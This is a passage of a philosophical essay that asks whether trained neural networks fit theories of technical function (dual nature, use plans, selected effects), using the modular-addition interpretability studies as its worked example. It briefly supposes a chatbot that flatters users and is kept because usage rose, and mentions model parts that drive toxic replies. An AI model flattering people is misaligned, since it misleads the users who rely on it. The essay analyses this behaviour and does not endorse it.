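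The comparison with crops fails most plainly on copying. Two plants of the same wheat variety differ in small ways, and even cuttings from one vine grow differently in different soils. But a copy of a network's weights can match the original exactly, so a thousand computers can run the same network at once. In this respect a network is like a novel or a computer program, which would count as a type with many instances under the earlier Stanford entry.

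Researchers with access to the file can also read every weight, change one and restore it without harming anything. No breeder can do that with a living plant, and few mechanics can do it with a running engine. But access to the weights wasn't enough to show Batson's team how their model adds, and they still needed to trace its activations.

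## The dual-nature thesis: how structure and purpose are linked

Someone can have every weight of a network, know what its developers want it for, and still not know how the weights do the job. Structure and purpose are also linked in simpler things, such as pencils and steam engines, and philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands built a research programme around that link. *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* (Kroes and Meijers, 2002) begins with two ways of describing the world. The physical description covers objects and the causes that act between them, while the intentional description covers people, and groups such as banks and governments, that act on beliefs and goals.

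A technical artifact, by which Kroes and Meijers mean something that engineers design, needs both a physical and an intentional description. A physicist could record the length, shape and hardness of a screwdriver without mentioning screws. Kroes and Meijers argue that the concept of a function never occurs in a physical description. One sign of this is that people judge how well a thing performs its function, whereas it makes no sense to say that a pebble performs badly as a pebble. But the intentional description isn't enough either, because wanting a rod to turn screws doesn't make it stiff enough to turn them.

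In *The dual nature of technical artefacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2006) describe technical artifacts as designed physical structures that realise functions, and these functions refer to human intentionality. They wanted to avoid treating a function as something added to a physical object, because that leaves its connection to anybody's mind unclear. They also wanted to avoid locating it only in the minds of designers and users, since it is then unclear how the function relates to this particular object. Engineers connect structure and function whenever they design something, so Kroes and Meijers proposed to study how they do it.

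### From structure to function and back

You can't deduce either description from the other. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, illustrates this with clocks and pencils. A clock is any device that keeps time, so you can know that something is a clock without knowing whether it has a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Someone who had never seen a pencil couldn't deduce that it is for writing, however carefully they measured the wood and the lead. They might discover that they can write with it, but they can also stir paint with it, so they still wouldn't know which use it was for.

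De Ridder takes a longer example from Kroes, the steam engine that Thomas Newcomen designed to drive water pumps. An explanation of how it works includes some physics, such as that steam takes up far more room than water, so cooling it in a closed cylinder leaves a partial vacuum. It also includes the layout of the boiler, valve, piston and great beam, and the sequence in which cold water condenses the steam, air pressure pushes the piston down, and the beam rocks. All this shows that the engine can drive a pump, but not that driving pumps is what it is for.

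Kroes tried to close this gap with rules of action. If the engine can drive a pump, anyone who wants to drive a pump has a reason to use it, and in that context it acquires a function. De Ridder replies that this reasoning would also give artifacts functions they don't have. An electric guitar can smash loudspeakers, so a rock star who wants to smash them has a reason to use one, but that isn't what guitars are for.

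De Ridder concludes that Kroes tried to answer two questions with a method suited to only one. We have to look at a thing's designers, users or history to find out what it is for, but we can explain how it does that by looking at the thing alone. Most people know what a television is for without knowing how it works, and a physiologist can explain how the heart pumps blood without a theory of why pumping is its function. The two questions are still connected, because a claim about a thing's function needs some evidence that the thing can perform it. A designer's intention to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks, for example, doesn't make the result a spacecraft.

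In *Mechanistic artefact explanation* (2006), de Ridder sets out what a good answer to "How does this thing work?" contains. An engineer can work from the top down, splitting the behaviour of the whole into simpler behaviours and saying which part is responsible for each. An engineer can also work from the bottom up, listing the parts, saying what their shape and material enable them to do, and showing how they together produce the behaviour of the whole. Thomas Edison did both in his phonograph patent. He wrote that the mouthpiece could take any form as long as its slots reinforced hissing consonants, which gives the part a role but leaves its construction open. For the cylinder, he specified the grooves, the surface material and the shaft, and showed how these made it possible to record a voice.

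The engineer ends up with a mapping between behaviours and parts. A behaviour may depend on several parts, each of which may also serve other behaviours. The explanation normally stops at the smallest parts on the assembly drawing, and anything below that level belongs to natural science.

Designers are supposed to have such an explanation. Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes of the Delft group made this explicit in 2003 with three conditions, which Vaccari quotes in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology* (2011). An artifact has a function if its designers intended it to have that function, determined its physical structure using their technical and scientific knowledge, and can use this knowledge to explain why the structure can perform the function.

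### What is missing for a trained network

The developers of a trained network intend it to have a function, but they can't explain why its weights perform that function. Their description of the function is also partial, because they can say what they want from the whole system but haven't given most of its internal parts a role, whereas Edison gave one to his mouthpiece.

Even for the whole system, the function may be hard to state. In *Reply to Critics*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) admit a similar difficulty with materials that have many uses, such as a plastic with certain optical properties that may end up in compact discs, cables or unbreakable windowpanes. The function of a language model that has been pretrained but not post-trained is hard to state for much the same reason.

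The structural description, by contrast, is complete. The file lists every weight, the program specifies every operation, and together they determine what the network computes from any input. Because software needs a computer to run on, Kroes and Meijers regard it as an incomplete artifact, which has its function only in combination with hardware. But engineers have designed and documented the hardware too.

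The philosopher David Baird proposed treating a device's function roughly as a function in the mathematical sense, a pairing of inputs with outputs. Kroes and Meijers answer that every physical system pairs inputs with outputs, so even a complete record of the pairing is just another structural description. Also, if whatever a device produced counted as what people wanted from it, no device could ever fail.

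The developers of a neural network know its structure and its purpose, but they can't explain how the structure achieves the purpose. Archaeologists, by contrast, sometimes know that an object is an artifact and can describe its structure, but don't know what it was for, as Kroes (2012) notes in *Technical artefacts*. Researchers have to work out how a network works after training, and they have got furthest with very small networks.

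### A network that adds on a clock face

In the best-known example, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. A clock does the same with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

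The network received two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The input represented the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, and training had to find a list of 128 values to represent each one. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, a penalty that keeps pulling the weights towards zero.

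For a long time the network did well only on the sums in its training data. After roughly ten thousand passes through those data, its error on the other sums fell sharply, and it eventually got almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues had chosen the task, the architecture, the data and the penalty, but they hadn't chosen a method of adding, and they couldn't yet explain the one the network had learned.

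When they examined it, they found that it used trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds numbers by adding their angles. It uses several circles at once, and the numbers go round them at different speeds. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 360° × k/113. The main network in the paper used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each frequency, it takes three steps:

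1. The embedding, a table that turns each symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb.
2. The attention step, which brings information about the two numbers together, and a layer of 512 units combine these into the sine and cosine of the total angle. The result matches two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
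3. The output weights compare this total with the angle of every possible answer c, which gives cos(w(a + b − c)).

The final score of an answer is a weighted sum over the frequencies:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Here αₖ is the weight that the network gives to frequency k. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, and 113 steps make a whole number of turns at every frequency. Every frequency therefore gives the right answer its highest score, and the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract the 113.

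A single frequency would leave very little margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. For the sum 100 + 50, the right answer is 37. The wrong answer 45 is off by 8, and at frequency 14 that error amounts to 14 × 8 = 112 steps of 1/113 of a turn. This is almost a full turn, so 45 scores nearly as well as 37. At frequencies 35 and 52, 45 scores much lower. The table counts all five frequencies equally for simplicity.

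| Frequency | Score for 37 (right) | Score for 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. If it was right, the output weights should pick up only about ten patterns from the 512 units, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and they did. Of those units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those 433 units' activations with values from the formula, the network worked almost as well. The predicted sum of cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in the final scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network worse, but removing all frequencies other than those five did not.

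This is a mechanistic explanation of the kind de Ridder describes. It splits addition into simpler behaviours and identifies the weights that carry out each one, with the work spread across many units. But as with Newcomen's engine, the explanation doesn't show what the network is for. One line of ordinary code adds modulo 113 perfectly, so nobody needed a network to do it. Nanda and colleagues made this one to study it, and someone who came across it could never deduce that purpose from the weights or even from the training objective.

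### The clock and the pizza

Similar networks can learn to add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59 and varied the attention step. With ordinary attention, the networks tended to learn the method Nanda's team had found, which Zhong's team calls the clock. When the researchers fixed the attention to always treat the two numbers alike, the networks learned a method the team calls the pizza.

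A pizza network also puts numbers on circles, but it begins by averaging the two points, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so later units can work out the sum from the midpoint. The drawback is that the midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the circle falls at the centre, where it carries no information about direction. At each frequency, the score for an answer c is therefore roughly

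|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's formula. The first shrinks towards zero when a and b are nearly opposite, so other frequencies have to make up for it. This factor also helps tell the methods apart, because a pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are and a clock network's don't. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the set-up or random starting weights could switch a network from one method to the other. Some networks ran more than one method in parallel.

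Later work added detail to these 2023 findings and partly revised them. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the units in a pizza network get from the midpoint to the cosines. The units together approximate the area under a curve, each contributing a thin rectangle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the apparently different methods are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a rough group of candidates. If this is right, whether a clock network and a pizza network add in the same way depends on how detailed the description is.

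In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues derived mathematically that training should favour sines and cosines in a simpler type of network. For this one task, researchers could now predict the general form of the solution before training, but not which frequencies a given run of Nanda's network would learn, since those vary with the random start.

### Whether the explanation can come afterwards

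The adding network worked before anyone could explain it. Whether that matters depends on what the dual-nature thesis is about. If the thesis is about what artifacts are, the network satisfied it as soon as it could add. People had made the network for a purpose, and its structure was adequate for that purpose whether or not anybody understood why. On this reading, Nanda and colleagues discovered an existing link between structure and purpose.

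The network fits the thesis less well if the thesis is about what designers do. Vermaas and Houkes require designers to use the same knowledge to determine the structure and to explain why it works. Nanda and colleagues can now explain why the network works, but they didn't use that knowledge to make it. Somebody could use it today to calculate suitable weights by hand, and the resulting adder would meet all the conditions even if it were nearly identical to the trained one. Kroes limits his account to artifacts that people make from a design. A network's architecture has a design in this sense, but its weights don't.

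Makers have often worked without full knowledge. A medieval swordsmith didn't know why plunging hot steel into water hardened it, but he knew what the blade, the edge and the hilt were each for. De Ridder expects an engineer to also explain how the properties of the materials produce the behaviour, though he accepts that in everyday life saying which part does what is often enough. A network's developers can't even say what most of its parts do.

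I think the structure-purpose link can hold without a designer's knowledge, but a user's confidence in a product often depends on that knowledge.

De Ridder assumes that designers are competent, which includes having correct beliefs about how their products work. This assumption, which the law supports, entitles people who know nothing about engines to rely on what a manufacturer says a car should do. A network's developers can't offer such beliefs about how it works, so they offer test results instead.

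A computer can check all 12,769 of the adding network's sums in a moment, so the explanation adds nothing to anyone's confidence that the network adds correctly. An explanation would be far more useful for a language model, which nobody can check on every possible input, but researchers have only fragments of one, such as the parallel paths for addition that Batson's team found in Claude.

### Objections to the thesis

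In *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, Mitcham (2002) suspects that the thesis continues Descartes's division between mind and body, which many philosophers have rejected. He also asks why artifacts should have only two natures, since they have chemical, structural and dynamic characteristics, as well as uses, adaptations and functions.

Kroes and Meijers reply that they aren't asking whether the mental reduces to the physical. Even if functions turned out to be physical properties, engineers would still have to work with both structural and functional descriptions. They count two natures because they classify every property as either intentional or non-intentional.

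That is true, but it hides a distinction that matters for networks. The list of weights and the account of circles and angles are both non-intentional descriptions of the adding network. The list is complete, but nobody could follow it, and most of the researchers' work went into getting from it to the simpler account, which people can follow. Mitcham's suspicion that two categories are too few seems justified here, although his worry about Descartes doesn't.

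In *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, Vaesen (2011) accepts that artifacts have a physical and an intentional side, but objects that the Delft philosophers reduce the intentional side to function. He describes a shop scale that the British company W&T Avery redesigned in the 1980s. The new model did the same job but had four main components instead of eight, and workers could fit them all from above, which made it cheaper to produce. He also cites an estimate that Microsoft released Windows 95 with over 13,000 defects that it had decided to fix later, because an early release was more profitable. The scale's simpler assembly and the Windows defects reflect the companies' aims without contributing to the products' functions.

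Kroes and Meijers replied to their critics nine years before Vaesen's paper, but he notes that in 2006 they acknowledged that their contributors had mainly approached the subject through function. His point also applies to networks, since a company may prefer a smaller model because it costs less to run. But it doesn't help with the features that make networks puzzling. The scale has fewer components because somebody wanted it to. Nobody wanted the adding network to use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, but an explanation of how it adds still has to mention them.

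Vaccari makes the deeper criticism that the Delft philosophers treat matter only as a limit on what people can justifiably believe about an artifact. They describe designers as intending, checking and explaining, but say little about making. In practice, furniture designers revise their ideas as they work with the wood, and text messaging began as a side feature of mobile phones. Vaccari thinks a theory of artifacts should be able to start from the material.

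Neural network training is stronger evidence for Vaccari's objection than furniture is. The adding network's method came from the data, the weight penalty and the random start, and the researchers formed their beliefs about it afterwards. A defender of the thesis could answer that it was meant to describe engineering practice, and Vaccari considers the dual-nature programme the strongest available theory of how people know about artifacts. But that defence works best where engineers know how their products work, and the makers of neural networks usually don't.

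### Identifying AI systems by what they must achieve

*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) proposes a way to classify AI systems that doesn't depend on knowing their internal parts. It starts from a theory by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who identify an artifact by its function, its operational principle and its normal configuration. The operational principle, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is how the parts work together to achieve the purpose. An aeroplane and a rocket both fly, for example, but on different principles. The normal configuration is the generally accepted arrangement of the parts.

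AI systems have what Ferrario calls a techno-function, such as predicting a credit score from financial data. But he finds that they generally have no standard arrangement of parts, and that what counts as working correctly varies with the setting. For example, a doctor in intensive care may need an explanation of each prediction, while the user of a spam filter doesn't. He therefore replaces the operational principle with trustworthiness. Designers commit a system to a list of requirements, which he calls contracts, such as keeping accuracy above 90%. Two systems of the same kind count as identical at a given time if they have the same contracts and overall level of trustworthiness.

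On Ferrario's account, two parcel-sorting machines with different networks inside can be identical as sorting machines, although he grants that managers who pay different maintenance bills may not be convinced. Two copies of a tool for detecting bone fractures stop being identical if one hospital retrains its copy carefully and the other neglects it. The account is less clear about when a single system remains the same over time. Ferrario's formula compares only two moments, so an app that gets worse and then returns to its old level under the same contracts should count as the same app. Yet when he discusses a fitness app with this history, he says it did not persist.

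Ferrario's approach suits buyers and regulators, who can check requirements without understanding the weights. But it avoids the gap between structure and purpose by not explaining how the two are linked. An operational principle in Polanyi's sense describes how the parts produce a result, whereas a contract to keep accuracy above 90% specifies only the result. A clock network and a pizza network add differently, but if both got every sum right, they would satisfy the same accuracy contract and count as identical. Ferrario does allow contracts about transparency, but if one required an account of the system's internal workings, developers could honour it only after somebody had discovered how the system worked.

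Leaving out the explanation matters most when the contracts cover fewer situations than the system will encounter. The two delivery-van networks described earlier would both satisfy a contract that covered only the trip in their training data. Their outputs differ for a long road without traffic lights, but as long as no contract covers such a road, they count as the same system under Ferrario's criterion.

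## Use plans: function fixed by how a thing is meant to be used

A contract such as Ferrario's, which requires 90% accuracy, specifies what a system must achieve but not how to use it. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, of the Delft group, think that a thing's function depends on what people are supposed to do with it. In *Produced to Use* (2009), they call this series of actions a use plan. A person carries out the actions to reach a goal, and at least one involves handling an object. To make coffee, for example, you pour water into the pot, fill the filter with grounds, and carry on until you have a fresh cup. This is a use plan for both the grounds and the coffee machine.

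### Designing the plan before the object

On this view, designing means above all working out a use plan and communicating it to other people. Designers describe an object only if the plan needs one that doesn't exist yet. In *Developing Plans of Use*, Vermaas and Houkes (2003) break the process into nine steps. The designer adopts a user's goal, or the closest goal that seems attainable, and works out a plan for reaching it. She then describes any new object the plan requires and how to manufacture it, checks that the description fits the plan, and explains the plan to users. Finally, she observes whether they reach the goal. If they don't, she can revise the plan, the object or her explanation.

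The object's internal construction matters here only because the plan would fail without it. Vermaas and Houkes give the example of a crew taking over a nuclear power station. If the crew knew only that the station produces electricity and what it is made of, they would know its function and structure but couldn't run it without training. Simpler objects seem to need no explanation because people have already learned that buttons are for pushing and handles for holding.

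Vermaas and Houkes deliberately leave out of their analysis the step in which designers turn a required function into a description of an object that can perform it. For a neural network, training replaces much of this step, and developers have to check the finished network against the use plan. The network can still have a function, since the theory concerns the use plan. However, Vermaas and Houkes suspected that their analysis suits software less well than household products, because software designers may focus on describing things that perform certain functions and think much less about use plans. Language models may fit the analysis better than most software, because developers publish much advice on how to prompt them.

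### The conditions for a function

Houkes and Vermaas call their account of functions the ICE theory, after the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories from which it borrows. It specifies when someone is justified in ascribing a function to a thing, relative to a use plan and to an "account", which is the person's evidence. In the 2009 version, a person justifiably ascribes a capacity to an item as its function if and only if:

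1. the person believes that the item has the capacity;
2. the person believes that the plan leads to its goals partly because of this capacity;
3. the person can justify both beliefs on the basis of the account;
4. the person has communicated the plan and testified to these beliefs, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them.

An earlier version, which De Ridder quotes, had a fourth condition that applied only to the designers, who must have intentionally selected the item for the capacity and intentionally communicated the plan to others. The newer wording no longer mentions selection, but Houkes and Vermaas still describe designers as people who select objects to play a role in a plan.

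The use plan for an electric kettle is to fill it between the two marks, put it on its base, press the switch, wait for the click, and pour. The goal is boiling water for tea. A tenant who has received a letter in Portuguese from her landlord might use a general-purpose language model. Her plan is to paste the letter into a chat window, ask for an English translation, check the names, dates and sums against the original, and read the result.

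| Condition | Kettle | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the capacity | It can boil a litre of water | It can turn Portuguese into accurate English |
| Belief that the capacity helps the plan succeed | The tea gets made partly because the water boils | The tenant understands the letter partly because the translation is accurate |
| Designer's justification | The physics of heating, and tests of prototypes | Scores on translation tests, and checks by bilingual readers |
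| User's justification | The leaflet, and experience with other kettles | The company's claims, and earlier translations |
| Communication | The leaflet, the water marks and the switch | The company's website, its help pages and the text box |

Both meet the conditions. The theory also rightly excludes rumbling and steaming up the window from the kettle's functions, because neither effect is why the plan succeeds. It likewise excludes increasing the manufacturer's share of the kettle market, which is a goal of the company and not of the plan it gives to customers.

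The main difference is in the designer's justification. Heating a litre of water from 20 °C to 100 °C takes about 335,000 joules. A 2,000-watt element supplies that in 168 seconds, so an engineer can predict before building the kettle that it will boil a litre in about three minutes. A developer has no comparable calculation for predicting how well a model will translate Portuguese.

The example was also easy because the plan was narrow. People ask the same model for recipes, computer code and advice about their marriages. Each time they type something and read the reply, but their goals differ. Houkes and Vermaas distinguish plans partly by their goals, so a general-purpose model has a separate function for each kind of task that meets the conditions. They noticed a milder version of this in mobile phones, which have so many features that they play a role in many definite use plans, or clearly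 in none. Saying that a language model is for "answering questions" is therefore too vague to test. A developer may be justified in saying that it is for translating Portuguese, but not that it is for translating a language that hardly appeared in the training data.

### Who writes the plan for a language model

In *Technical Artefacts and Agentive Roles*, Houkes and Vermaas distinguish the user and the maker from the product designer and the manufacturer. The people who design a kettle usually work for the company that sells it, and customers just follow the instructions. But different parties can fill these roles, and several can write use plans for a language model.

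Suppose a travel company builds a chatbot on a model it rents from an AI developer. Under the developer's plan, the travel company sends the model standing instructions with each customer's message and displays the reply. Vermaas and Houkes likewise describe designing components as making plans for other designers. The travel company then writes a second plan for its customers, who are meant to say where they want to go, check the suggestions and book. A customer who types a request is normally carrying out this second plan, even though she chooses the words herself.

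She may also discover that the chatbot writes good birthday poems. Vermaas and Houkes count anyone who develops a use plan and communicates it to others as a designer, even if they make no new object. So if she posts her discovery on a forum, she has designed a new use for the chatbot. If she keeps it to herself, nobody has communicated the plan, so the fourth condition fails. She can still use the chatbot to write poems, but that isn't one of its functions. This matches the ordinary difference between using a chair as a ladder and saying that chairs are for climbing on, though it sounds a little strict.

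### What the companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document describing how they intend their models to behave, and both use these documents to guide training. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's, which covers its Claude models, is called a constitution. The Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's most basic rules outrank the instructions of businesses that build on the model, and those generally outrank the instructions of users. Anthropic has a broadly similar arrangement. Both documents largely establish who may plan how the model is used, and they leave most of the detailed planning to others, within limits the developers set.

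These documents are good evidence that the developers have communicated something, as the fourth condition requires. But unlike a hairdryer's leaflet, the Model Spec and the constitution mostly describe what the model should do rather than what the user should do. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. Someone who wants to know how to word a request, or which answers to double-check, has to look in the companies' help pages. The documents also leave out how reliably a model performs each task, which developers report separately in their test results. Nor do they identify the internal parts that produce the intended behaviour.

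Nor can a statement of intention justify a belief in a capacity, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

Developers also try to prevent uses they don't want. Vermaas and Houkes distinguish two ways of doing this, using doors as an example. The words "push" and "pull" help people who want to use a door correctly, while a mechanical closer shuts the door even when people want to leave it open. Published usage rules are like the words on the door. Filters, and training a model to refuse certain requests, are more like the closer, but less dependable.

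### Whether tests are enough

The ICE theory drops Vermaas and Houkes's earlier demand that designers be able to explain how a thing's structure performs its function. It requires only that people can justify their beliefs, and De Ridder describes what can count as justification. A newcomer can rely on what someone tells her or what is printed on the package, and a keen amateur can rely on having taken similar devices apart. Engineers will typically have a full explanation, and often prototype tests too. De Ridder regards an explanation of how a thing works as very good evidence that it has a capacity, but not as the only acceptable kind.

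The history of aspirin suggests that he is right. The German company Bayer began selling it in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors in 1950 were clearly justified in calling it a painkiller.

How much confidence tests can justify depends on how many there are and what they cover. Suppose a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a serious error. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of a clean run would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. But if people send the model a million requests a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly a thousand serious errors daily. The estimate also holds only while requests resemble those in the sample, and users constantly invent new kinds.

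An explanation of why something works can also predict what it will do in untested cases. An engineer who knows why a kettle works can tell, without testing one there, that water will boil well below 100 °C on a high mountain. The developer of a language model mostly can't predict from the weights how it will respond to an unfamiliar request. So while tests alone can justify the belief that a model has a particular capacity, such as translating ordinary letters, they give much weaker support to the belief that it will behave acceptably whatever anyone asks, which is closer to what the published statements describe.

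This limit also applies to users. In *Knowledge of artefact functions*, Houkes argues that people know the proper functions of artifacts mainly through testimony and a social division of labour. The tenant trusts the developer much as she trusts the kettle manufacturer. But the developer's word can't justify her in believing more than the developer's own evidence supports.

Some philosophers object to requiring any justification. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga argues that a thing can have a function that nothing of its kind has ever been able to perform. The function of the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is to protect people from the evil eye, which doesn't exist. If a company sold a language model for detecting lies in emails without any evidence that it could, customers would probably complain that the model didn't do what it was for. Houkes and Vermaas would have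 to answer that the company claimed a function for the model without justification. This answer seems acceptable, since the customers can hold the company to its claim whether or not the model really had the function.

### Capacities and uses that nobody planned

Some capacities are discovered only after a model is released. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that an existing OpenAI model solved far more arithmetic problems when the sentence "Let's think step by step" came before its answer. On one set of problems, its score rose from about 18% to about 79%. The researchers had found and published a better use plan without changing the weights, which makes them designers in Vermaas and Houkes's sense.

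Houkes and Vermaas describe aspirin similarly. People took it to relieve pain for decades, but doctors now also prescribe a small daily dose to prevent blood clots. The same tablet is therefore a painkiller in one use plan and a blood thinner in another. Their final definition of an artifact allows for this. It requires that someone produced the object for some purpose and that the object has a function in a use plan, but the function can differ from that purpose.

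The theory is less helpful before anyone has a plan. If a model can find ways to break into computers and nobody has noticed, breaking into computers is not its function, just as heating a room is not the function of a television. But people assessing whether the model is dangerous still need to know about the capacity, and calling it one of the "other things that the artefact can do" doesn't help them judge how serious it is.

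Vermaas and Houkes say more about unplanned uses, because they separate proper use from rational use. Proper use follows the designers' plan, and rational use follows a plan that the user has good reason to think will work. One of them used a hairdryer's monotonous noise to soothe a baby, which was improper but rational. Asking the travel chatbot to correct a short computer program may also be improper but rational, if the user can run the program to check the result. Asking it how much insulin to inject is neither proper nor rational. Proper use can still fail when the designers recommend something the product does badly.

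### Whether designers have a privileged say

The philosopher Beth Preston gives designers less authority. She recognises two kinds of function. One is whatever a thing currently contributes to a larger system. The other, its proper function, comes from a history in which people kept reproducing things of that kind because they performed well. An inventor's intention can't create such a history, which depends on whether the invention works for the people who use it. If the customers of a writing assistant mostly used it to rehearse job interviews, and the company kept producing new versions for that reason, rehearsing interviews would become a proper function, whatever purpose the company had documented.

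Maarten Franssen, who belonged to the same Delft programme as Houkes and Vermaas, also starts from users. He argues that calling something a good drill means that a person who wants to make a hole has a reason to use it. A designer's word therefore seems to matter only as evidence that users have such a reason. If a drill makes poor holes, its designer's intentions don't give anyone a reason to drill with it.

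Houkes and Vermaas can reply that anybody can be a designer. *Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas 2010) puts the intentions of designers first, but uses the word "designer" in what they admit is a liberal and non-standard way. It counts Alexander Graham Bell, who in their account developed the telephone to help people with poor hearing, as well as the engineers who later adapted it for general communication and parents who use a telephone to listen in on a sleeping child. Professional designers usually have more authority because society recognises their plans as standard, and they can lose this status by making mistakes. Houkes and Vermaas can also reply to Franssen that most people cannot check a kettle's wiring, so the word of a competent designer gives them a reason to use it.

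This reply is convincing for kettles, but less so for language models. Millions of users try a model on far more varied tasks than any company could test, and experienced users may well know better than the developer what it is good for in their own work. Accepting the reply also means conceding a good deal to Preston, because if anyone who devises and shares a plan counts as a designer, the authority really belongs to shared plans.

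Preston and the Delft philosophers still disagree about effects that no plan includes. Suppose people return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, and its developer keeps the flattering version because usage rose, without realizing why it rose. Flattery then has the kind of history that Preston says gives a thing a proper function, but for Houkes and Vermaas it is a side effect, since nobody has communicated a plan that relies on it. Artiga mentions totem poles, which can strengthen a group's identity without anyone intending it. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, argues that technologies can have harmful functions nobody intended and that researchers can identify these empirically. Preston's approach better explains why the chatbot flatters people, though the use plan is a better guide to what the company has promised them.

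### Parts that no plan mentions

A kettle switches itself off when steam heats a strip made of two metals, which bends and breaks the circuit. On the ICE theory, the strip has a function even if customers have never heard of it. Its supplier gives kettle makers a plan for using it, which is to mount it in the path of the steam, and the kettle makers choose it because it bends.

The rough estimator of sums in Anthropic's small Claude model has no use plan. But Houkes and Vermaas also have a weaker category. According to *Engineering, science and biology*, a chapter of *Technical Functions*, their ICE theory covers "functional roles", which people ascribe by analysing how something works, without any use plan. The estimator clearly has such a role, since it narrows down the size of the answer.

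But the ten persona-like parts that OpenAI's researchers found have roles too, because they help produce the toxic and sarcastic replies that developers try to prevent. Analyzing what each part contributes therefore doesn't show that the model is supposed to contain the estimator and not the personas. The plan for the whole model supports that distinction only indirectly, because it calls for correct sums and excludes toxic replies without mentioning either kind of part. If the estimator has a function of its own, that function must come from somewhere else. The most obvious candidate is training, which presumably strengthened the estimator because it helped the model get sums right.

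## Whether training gives functions to a network's internal parts

Nobody designed the part of Claude that roughly estimates sums, just as nobody designed the heart. Biologists still readily say that the heart is for pumping blood, so philosophers of biology have had to explain functions without appealing to a designer. Some explain a part's function by what it contributes to the system it belongs to, and others by why the part is there.

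### What a part does and why it is there

Robert Cummins set out the theory of causal-role functions in *Functional Analysis* (1975). People often explain how a system can do something by dividing that ability into simpler abilities of its parts. On Cummins's definition, a part has the function of doing X in a system if it can do X there and a good explanation of some ability of the whole system relies on the part's ability to do X. Pumping is a function of the heart because an explanation of how blood circulates relies on the heart's ability to pump.

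Functions in this sense depend on which ability one wants to explain. Making sounds counts as a function of the heart if one wants to explain how a doctor detects a faulty valve through a stethoscope, because the explanation relies on those sounds. Cummins accepted that such functions are easy to find, but he thought some analyses much more worthwhile than others. An analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's ability and different in kind from it, and when the parts work together in a complex way. The account of addition in Claude does fairly well by this standard, since none of the paths it describes can produce the full sum by itself.

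The estimator clearly has a causal-role function, but so does anything that helps by luck. Eaton borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Wright in which a small nut works loose in an engine, lands under the screw that adjusts a valve, and happens to correct the valve's bad setting. The engine now depends on the nut, but it would be odd to say that the nut is for adjusting valves.

According to the theory of selected-effects functions, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s and 1990s, a part has the function of doing X if earlier parts of the same type did X, doing X helped the organisms that had them survive and reproduce, and this is partly why the part exists now. Ancestral hearts pumped blood and also thumped, but only the pumping helped their owners leave descendants, so the heart's function is to pump blood. The nut has no history of this kind, so it has no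 function on this theory.

At first sight, the estimator has no function under the theory either, because a network has no parents and the estimator didn't inherit its form from earlier estimators. The theory can apply to a network only if something other than natural selection can confer functions.

### Functions from learning

Justin Garson proposes such an extension in *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* (2019). People use certain brain structures for reading, but writing was invented too recently for evolution to have shaped those structures for it. Garson thinks they can still have the function of reading, because selection also takes place within a single brain. On his generalized theory, a function of a thing is an activity that caused it to be copied or retained more than other things in the same population.

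His definition contains three conditions:

1. There is a population of items that differ in what they do.
2. Some of them are copied or last longer because of what they do.
3. The items affect one another's chances, so that one tends to gain at another's expense.

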